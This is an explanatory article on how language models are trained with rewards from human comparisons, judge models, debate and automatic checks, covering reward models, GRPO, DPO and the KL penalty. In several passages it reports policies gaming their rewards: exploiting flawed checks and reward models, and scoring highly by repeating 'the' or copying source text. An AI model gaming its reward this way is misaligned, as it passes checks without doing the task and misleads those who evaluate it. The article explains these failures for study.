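# Reward sources for training language models: human feedback, judge verdicts and debate

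## What a reward is and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and, usually, to answer a question rather than just continue it. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give answers that people prefer or that are correct. People, other language models and simple computer programs can all supply the reward, at very different cost and with different kinds of error.

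### A language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities to responses is called a policy. Training changes the probabilities by changing the model's parameters, θ, which are billions of internal numbers.

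A reward is one number assigned to one response to one prompt. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward of its responses, whether or not the rewards accurately reflect their quality.

In a single training step the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, a scorer gives each response a reward, and an algorithm adjusts θ. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils the adjustment down to one line. For a whole response it reads:

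$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand factor, ∇ log π, is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the probability of this response. A is a number expressing how good the response was. The response becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, and the change is larger the further A is from zero. This is the policy gradient, and it carries no information about why a response was good. When one number covers the whole response, as is common, every token gets the same A, including tokens that contributed nothing.

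### Scoring a response against its siblings

The raw reward could serve as A, but the resulting updates are noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that prompt, and use the difference, which is the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline, typically one about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's own average becomes the baseline:

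$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r_i is the reward of response i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose one of eight responses to a hard question earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The rewarded response has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or +2.65, and each of the others has an advantage of −0.38. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when calculating the standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the rewarded response and weakly away from each of the others.

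Had four of the eight earned the reward, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success counts for more than a routine one. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation, because the division inflates the weight of questions on which nearly all responses get the same result. Without it, however, questions with one success in many attempts count for less, and these may be the ones most worth learning from. When all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out for questions that are much too easy or much too hard.

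If a scorer gives all eight responses half a point too much, training is unaffected, because subtracting the mean cancels the excess. But an error on a single response can do damage. If the only rewarded response is wrong, the policy moves towards it with the full weight of +2.65 and away from the other seven, which may include a correct one.

GRPO as published also limits how far one update can shift the policy's response probabilities, and it includes a KL penalty, which grows as those probabilities move away from the starting model's. Lambert reports that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch this penalty off.

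### Why written examples are not enough

Developers also write good answers and train the model to reproduce them, usually before any reinforcement learning. This approach is simpler, but it has limits.

An example gives the model one response to copy. It does not show which of two responses is better or which responses to avoid, whereas a negative advantage shows the model what to avoid. Copying also does not reliably teach the property that made the example good. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to imitate human repairs using 22,000 faulty programs paired with their repairs. The model learned to make small, local edits like the human ones, but its edits often failed to fix the fault. Their explanation is that the examples show the size of an edit directly but its correctness only implicitly.

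DeepSeek-AI (2025) argued in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model trained to replicate human reasoning can do no better than the people who supplied it. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written reasoning to copy. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This one run shows that a policy can improve a great deal on reward alone, though it does not prove that imitation limits a model to human performance.

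Instead of examples, reinforcement learning needs a score for whatever the policy produces during training. Responses scored in advance become less useful as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers sampled once from the initial model with training on correct answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two methods did about equally well early on, but the fresh samples later gave clearly better results because the policy no longer wrote like the initial model.

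Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero required scoring about 5.3 million responses, because each of its 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece. A person who spent one minute on each response and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to score them all. It could take even longer, since responses could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

Even machine scoring can be too expensive. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of having language models grade answers to medical questions against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Claude Opus 4.6, grading one criterion at a time, cost $133.20 per 1,000 tasks. Gemma 4 26B, a small open model grading up to three criteria at a time, cost $0.45. At those rates, grading 5.3 million responses would cost roughly $710,000 with Opus and $2,400 with Gemma. The team used the expensive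 models to evaluate the finished policies but considered them too expensive for training.

### Who or what decides

A usable reward has to come from something that runs quickly, cheaply and without supervision. The main sources differ in who or what ultimately decides that one response deserves a higher reward than another.

| Source of the reward | Who or what decides | What produces the number during training |
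|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (RLHF) | People who pick the better of two responses | A reward model, a network fitted to their choices |
| A judge's verdict (RLAIF) | A language model | The same model, assessing each response, often against a rubric |
| A verdict after debate | A language model that has read opposing arguments | The judge, once models have argued over the response |
| An automatic check (RLVR) | A rule fixed in advance | A program that compares answers or runs tests |

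Reinforcement learning for language models can use human feedback (RLHF), AI feedback (RLAIF) or verifiable rewards (RLVR), and developers often combine them. DeepSeek-AI trained the full DeepSeek-R1 model, the successor to R1-Zero, with automatic checks on mathematics, code and logic, and with reward models on general requests. The categories can also overlap. DeepSeek-R1's reward model for helpfulness worked like one in RLHF, but it learned from 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek language model instead of by people.

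### Automatic checks

The automatic check is the easiest of the four to understand. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) named the method, which keeps RLHF's training objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function returns a fixed positive reward if the response is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise.

Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives examples from math and code. In the math example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, reasons through the problem and puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the boxed number and compares it with 77. If they match, the reward is 1, however the model reached the answer. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs. A Fibonacci function, for example, must return 0 for input 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. Usually all the tests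 must pass for a reward of 1, though some developers give partial credit.

The team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. Lambert explains that "verifiable" fits better because, while a mathematics problem has one correct answer to compare against, many programs can pass the same tests, and none of them has to be written beforehand. The method requires a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists areas where such checks exist, including mathematics, unit-tested code, formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games that can be won or lost.

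That requirement also limits which tasks the method can be used for. If a model explains opportunity cost to a student, no program can score the explanation as 1 or 0, because its quality depends on clarity, completeness and what the student already knows. According to *RubricHub* (2026), researchers turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks because the method needs a clear ground truth. A rubric breaks "good" into smaller criteria, but a person or model still has to decide whether a response meets each one.

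Where it applies, RLVR has the advantage of using no learned scorer whose mistakes a policy can exploit. DeepSeek-AI avoided reward models for reasoning tasks after observing that policies exploited them in long training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names only one way for RLVR to fail, which is that a response passes the check without being correct, for example because the tests are weak. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed check, ordinary RLVR collapsed into exploiting the flaw.

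Their bug-fixing experiment suggests that there is more than one failure mode. RLVR produced repairs that passed the tests far more often than imitation did, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. The repairs were correct but would still have annoyed a programmer who wanted a two-line fix. A check rewards only what it tests for, so any other quality of the response can change during training.

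### The check as a reference line

Automatic checks are also useful in experiments on the other sources of reward. The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one policy on competition-style mathematics problems. Some copies were rewarded according to the verdict of a weaker language model that never saw the correct answers, and others according to an automatic comparison with the correct answer. The researchers call this RLVR run the roofline because it approximates what the policy could reach if the reward made no mistakes. On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% under the judge alone and at 77.3% under RLVR. The 4.7-point difference is an estimate of the accuracy lost to the judge's errors, and a better way of judging should recover part of it.

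The line is approximate. In the same study, the gap between reward on the training problems and reward on new ones was wider with RLVR than with the judge, so a perfectly accurate reward does not guarantee the best possible policy.

The researchers acknowledge that the setup is artificial, since anyone who had the correct answers would train on them directly. They chose mathematics because the answers let them measure when a reward was undeserved, but they are interested in tasks with no answer key, such as summarising very long documents or weighing competing values. Applying the results to those tasks assumes that judges make similar mistakes there as in mathematics, which an experiment confined to mathematics cannot test.

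### The reward and what it stands for

In such experiments the correct answer is the ground truth, and the reward used in training is a proxy for it. In other settings the ground truth is often unavailable. Plesner and colleagues describe three levels of judge. The top level is an oracle that is always right, which does not exist in practice. The middle level consists of strong, expensive models that researchers use in place of the oracle to evaluate a policy. The bottom level is the cheap judge that supplies the reward. Two human experts checked 50 gradings by Claude Opus 4.6 and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

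A proxy's effect on training depends on what kinds of mistakes it makes, as well as how many. Plesner and colleagues compare the judge to a teaching assistant who sometimes marks homework wrongly. Suppose two assistants each mismark three answers in ten, but one slips at random and the other gives full marks to anything longer than two pages. The second assistant's students will learn to write more than two pages, because that gets them full marks.

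## How human comparisons become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a limited number of responses, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores everything the policy generates during training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that became standard. The OpenAI team used it to turn GPT-3, a model trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions.

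### From a prompt to a choice

The first step is to train the model to imitate responses written by people. Lambert points out that a model fresh from pretraining, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", may continue with similar questions instead of answering. OpenAI therefore first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human-written responses. The resulting supervised model usually generates the first responses for people to compare, provides the initial parameters of the policy and often of the reward model, and serves as the fixed reference for the KL penalty.

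Next, the model answers each prompt several times, sampling its tokens at random so that the responses differ. People then say which response they prefer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked for comparisons instead of scores because people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores.

About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT. They saw a prompt with one response at a time, rated the response's overall quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then saw all four to nine responses to the prompt together and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

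The reward model learned only from the order of the responses. Its training formula didn't use the ratings or the yes-or-no answers, and the team dropped the ties. The label for each remaining pair records only which response won.

In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert compares two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Most people would pick the first, but the label does not show whether they picked it for its accuracy, its detail or its more serious tone. It also does not show whether the winner was correct or merely the better of two wrong answers, or by how much it won. The reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of other pairs, and it can learn to reward any feature that tends to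 go with winning, even if that feature is not why people chose the response.

The label also depends on who chooses and what instructions they are given. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. While they labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed that order for the final evaluation, so the reward model had been trained on different priorities. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and where they disagreed, the label recorded only one person's view.

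Meta's Llama 2 team recorded how strongly raters preferred the winning response and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two scores when the preference was strong. According to Lambert, the team dropped this for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training scaled up.

### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. The training data contains people's choices but no target scores. The model is therefore trained to produce scores that would explain those choices, which requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices.

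The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength p, which is positive, and that response A beats response B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so one writes each strength as p = eʳ, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's strength then gives

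$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a loss, a quantity for training to reduce. For one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

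$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 and the rejected one 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the choice is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater had picked the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected response, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change it.

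The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. A score therefore has no meaning on its own. The InstructGPT team shifted all the scores so that the human-written responses averaged zero. People also only compare responses to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't show whether a good poem should score higher than a good proof.

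The size of a gap reflects how consistently people choose, not how much they care. The model learns a large gap if nearly everyone slightly prefers a tidier layout, but a gap close to zero if people split evenly over a serious matter. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is very wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed instead that people choose at random 10% of the time, so no predicted probability could exceed 95%.

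Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the fitted scores predicted the choices of new people. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only about as often, so much of the remaining error may come from disagreement between people. Because the contractors had all passed the same screening, the test does not show how well the scores would fit the wider public.

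### Training the policy without letting it drift

A reward model supplies the scores, so reinforcement learning can run without people scoring each response. Each InstructGPT policy generated 256,000 responses in training. By the published figures, contractors had ranked between 130,000 and 300,000 responses, so a single run saved little human labour. The saving came from using one reward model to train policies of three different sizes.

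Raising the score is only part of the aim. The full objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets how much drifting away from it costs. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π_ref). In practice, the training program subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each response. A response that the policy now produces ten times as often as the starting model did loses β × ln 10, or 2.3β.

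Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It encourages the policy to keep trying varied responses instead of settling on one, and it keeps those responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on. On very different text, the scores become unreliable and the policy can raise them without improving, a problem called overoptimisation.

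The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

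The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This formula has the same form as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, but the reward model scores A 0 and B 1.

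| | Reward | Starting probability | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0 | 0.9 | 0.549 | 0.0004 |
| Second response | 1 | 0.1 | 0.451 | 0.9996 |

At β = 0.5, the second response's weight grows by a factor of e², or 7.39, from 0.1 to 0.739. The first keeps its weight of 0.9. Dividing both by their sum, 1.639, gives the probabilities in the table. The best policy still gives the lower-scoring response more than half the time, because shifting more probability to the second response would increase the penalty by more than the reward. Always giving the second response would produce a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15, for a total below zero. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the starting model's higher probability for the first response has almost no effect.

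The multiplication also limits what the policy can become. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. At β = 0.1, a response that started at one in a million and earned a reward of 1, while every other response earned 0, would reach only about 2%.

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The exact optimum would therefore put nearly all the probability on whatever the reward model scored highest. A run of 256,000 responses must have stopped far short of that, so the length of training probably limited how far the policy moved at least as much as the penalty did.

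Even so, the trained policies did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on pretraining text, and the contractors liked the responses just as much.

### Going back for fresh comparisons

The cycle can then repeat. Developers sample responses from the trained policy, people compare them, the reward model learns from the new pairs, and the policy trains against the updated scores. Ouyang and colleagues did this to a limited extent, since most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

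Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without the repetition by using only comparisons of behaviour from the beginning of training. Their policies played video games, and a program with access to the true scores made the comparisons in place of people. The reward model captured only part of what the game rewarded. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

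### Skipping the reward model

The formula for the optimum led to a shortcut. If every reward has a matching best policy, one can turn the formula round and read the reward off the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where h* is log(π*/π_ref), which is positive for responses that the best policy gives more often than the starting model does.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the policy being trained in place of π* and obtained a loss with no reward model in it:

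$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where h_θ is log(π_θ/π_ref), the same quantity for the policy in training.

In the two-response example, with the optimal probabilities at β = 0.5, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × ln(0.451/0.1) − 0.5 × ln(0.549/0.9), which comes to 1 and matches the original difference in reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. This doesn't require generating text or running a separate reward model. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO.

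The drawback of DPO is that the policy learns only from responses already in the dataset. Ordinary RLHF also begins with a fixed set of comparisons, but its reward model can score new responses. If those scores are accurate, they show which of the policy's current habits are good. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two responses in a comparison, so it can fall even when both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further. Lambert reports that this happens in practice, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to responses the data never covered.

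Theorists describe the problem in terms of coverage, which is roughly how well the sampled responses represent those the ideal policy would give. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that methods like DPO need data with much broader coverage than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning can generate good responses that are missing from the data.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed a version of DPO that collects comparisons of new responses from the current policy in each round. Each update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next batch is more informative. They proved that the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows as ln(1/ε), whereas for any method limited to samples from the starting model it can grow as 1/ε². Cutting the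 error from 0.1 to 0.01 would double the first number and multiply the second by 100. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the policy has a simple mathematical form, so these figures would not carry over to a real language model. In their experiments, fresh sampling also beat the fixed dataset.

Coverage may be only part of the explanation. A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also found a clear advantage for fresh sampling, but neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data convincingly explained it. Policies trained on fixed data were better at telling good responses from bad ones than policies trained on their own samples, but worse at writing good ones.

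Fresh samples do not always help. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives mathematical examples in which the policy cannot represent the ideal behaviour. In one, RLHF finds the best available policy, while DPO reaches the same worse policy with or without fresh samples. In another, a reward model that is too flexible overfits, and DPO performs better than RLHF.

Lambert interprets the experiments as showing that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. DPO is therefore a reasonable first choice for a team without the equipment for reinforcement learning. The team can make up part of the difference by collecting new comparisons between rounds.

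### From backflips to chatbots

Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare pairs of video clips of their behavior, each one or two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did.

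By 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models, but the policies learned to copy sentences out of the source text, which the raters liked and the researchers did not. Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by training the raters more closely and checking their agreement with the researchers throughout. Their policy with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate, were preferred 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap for their larger policy.

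In the best known of the three results, from 2022, contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is limited evidence for RLHF in particular, because InstructGPT had also learned from written examples and GPT-3 had not. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on the examples alone, which is stronger evidence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had trained the model using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

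### The place of RLHF in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, whose account runs to late November 2026, developers typically combine imitation of written examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR). The fully public Tulu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million examples for the first stage, a million preference pairs for the second and 10,000 prompts for the third. Since then, developers have put the added computing power mainly into reinforcement learning, and most of the gains in reasoning have come from training with automatic checks.

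Preference training still handles qualities that no program can check. Lambert describes its main effect as a change in style, broadly defined to include tone, format, warmth and length. For example, if someone is panicking about a presentation the next day, a model could curtly tell them to practise and stop worrying, or calmly suggest one rehearsal and some rest. People can compare the two replies and choose the one they prefer.

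Increasingly, however, people do not make the comparisons. Human preference data can cost between $100,000 and $1 million, more than most open projects can afford, and the popular public datasets now mostly contain choices made by a strong language model. Two open models released in 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on responses labeled according to which model had written them. Every preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters, and every rejected one came from a model with 0.6 billion.

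## Whether RLHF is reinforcement learning

RLHF takes its training algorithms from reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about whether it is reinforcement learning in the full sense. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but also about how long developers can usefully keep optimising, whether a simpler method would work as well, and whether the training rewards a model for planning ahead.

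### The full problem

In the textbook problem, a policy acts in an environment over many steps. At step t it observes a state s_t and chooses an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state that depends on both. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a set of slides, defines this as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count. The aim is to maximise the expected total from the first step to the last, step T, with r_t standing for the reward at step t:

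$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Because rewards add up, an action that earns nothing now can still be best if it leads to a better state, as when a chess player gives up a piece to win the game.

A contextual bandit is a smaller problem than full reinforcement learning. The policy sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next situation. A news site that picks one headline for each visitor faces roughly this problem. *Bandit problems* (2019), a set of study notes, places contextual bandits between the simplest bandits, which have only one situation, and full reinforcement learning. According to *2.8 Associative Search*, the problem becomes full reinforcement learning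 when actions also affect the next situation.

Four features of the full reinforcement learning problem matter in this dispute: actions that change later states, cumulative reward, exploration, and a reward that defines success. RLHF on single chatbot responses has some of them.

If each token is an action, actions change later states only by making the text longer, and if the whole response is the action, there is no later state. Reward hardly accumulates, since the reward model gives one score at the end and the earlier tokens incur only the KL penalty. The policy explores by sampling varied responses and learning which ones score well, but it searches a narrow region. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, whereas policies in classic reinforcement learning often start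 out random. The reward is a prediction of which response people would choose, not a definition of success.

### The reward as a "vibe check"

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, focused on the last of these points in an August 2024 post, *RLHF is just barely RL*. The post compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned to win by playing games and eventually surpassed the best human players.

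Karpathy then imagines training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would look at pairs of board positions and pick the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate these impressions, which Karpathy calls a "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions that scored well. But a position that looks good may still be losing. Worse, the program would soon find odd positions, unlike any that people had compared, that the reward model scored very highly by accident.

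The same thing happens with language models, according to Karpathy. A policy may start answering many prompts by repeating the word "the", because the reward model happens to score this highly. Developers can add such responses to the reward model's training data, but further training then produces others that also score highly, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo's training could continue because the rules of Go determine who has won.

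Karpathy nevertheless thinks RLHF improves chatbots because it relies on people judging answers, which is easier than writing them. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, for example, but could pick the best of several.

Karpathy's objection concerns what the reward measures. A Go program trained on people's impressions of board positions would still choose moves, change the board and try to raise its total reward. By the textbook definition, it would be doing reinforcement learning with a poor reward. Karpathy uses the term more narrowly, for optimisation that keeps producing better results the longer it runs. Whether RLHF qualifies in that sense depends on how long training can continue before errors in the reward model stop the results from improving, which experiments can measure.

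### The whole response as one action

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object to the structure of the problem. They analyse GRPO with rewards from an automatic check, as in DeepSeek-R1, but RLHF on single responses has the same structure.

In one formulation of RLHF, each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens the policy has already chosen, so the policy receives no new information as it generates the response. The reward comes at the end, and GRPO credits every token equally, regardless of which ones mattered. One can therefore treat the whole response as a single action, with the prompt as the context, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions.

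Samineni and colleagues then argue that GRPO amounts to a form of supervised learning. They drop the KL penalty and assume that updates are small enough for GRPO's limit on their size not to matter. Since all the tokens in a response share one advantage, it can move outside the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 and 1, every correct response to a prompt has the same advantage, A⁺, and every wrong one has the same advantage, A⁻. For the first update on a group of G responses, this leaves

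$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{G}\left[A^{+}\sum_{\text{correct } y}\frac{\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|} \;+\; A^{-}\sum_{\text{wrong } y}\frac{\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. Ordinary fine-tuning on a response also moves the model in the direction ∇ log π. The update therefore fine-tunes on the correct responses and does the reverse on the wrong ones, after which the policy generates new responses and the process repeats. The researchers call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning.

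The two methods still differ in that GRPO gives rare successes extra weight, while the fine-tuning method weights correct and wrong responses equally. The team compared them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It also used the MATH-500 problems to test models trained on GSM8K. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

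| Model and test | GRPO | Fine-tuning on correct responses | Fine-tuning on correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1 | – | 91.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.7 | 44.0 | 37.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 34.0 | 48.6 | 49.4 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on both kinds of response scored within two points of GRPO for every model. The gaps were sometimes larger on the other tests, with GRPO 5.5 points ahead in one case and 15 points behind in another. Fine-tuning is simpler and competitive with GRPO, but these results do not show that the two methods are equivalent in practice.

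The formula also helps explain why responses often grow longer during training. Dividing by |y| spreads the penalty for a wrong response over its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. On Countdown, GRPO made wrong responses much longer and correct ones only slightly longer. Samineni and colleagues conclude that growing length is weak evidence of better reasoning. Developers can remove this effect by changing how the algorithm scales for length, without changing the structure of the problem.

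One can also argue the reverse, that the fine-tuning method is itself a simple form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary supervised learning, someone supplies the right responses. Here the policy generates its own, a check scores them, and the update makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely, which is a policy gradient.

Ahmadian and colleagues also treated the response as a single action, but concluded that developers should use simpler reinforcement learning. PPO estimates the value of every unfinished response, which seemed unnecessary when only finished responses receive a score. They replaced PPO with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method from 1992, and improved win rates by 3.2% to 20.3% across several models and datasets. A variant that uses the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline also beat DPO.

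Calling the task a "bandit" problem can make it sound easier than it is. Nothing unexpected happens between moves in a sliding-tile puzzle, so a person could choose every move in advance, but finding the right sequence still takes planning. Textbooks treat bandits as part of reinforcement learning, so the structural objection shows that chatbot training is a special case of reinforcement learning in which no environment responds to the policy.

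The objection also does not apply to every use of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing policies that acted over many steps. Each action affected what happened next, and the policy maximised the sum of learned rewards over time. Most of that structure disappeared when developers applied the method to single responses.

### Maximising a reward or updating a belief

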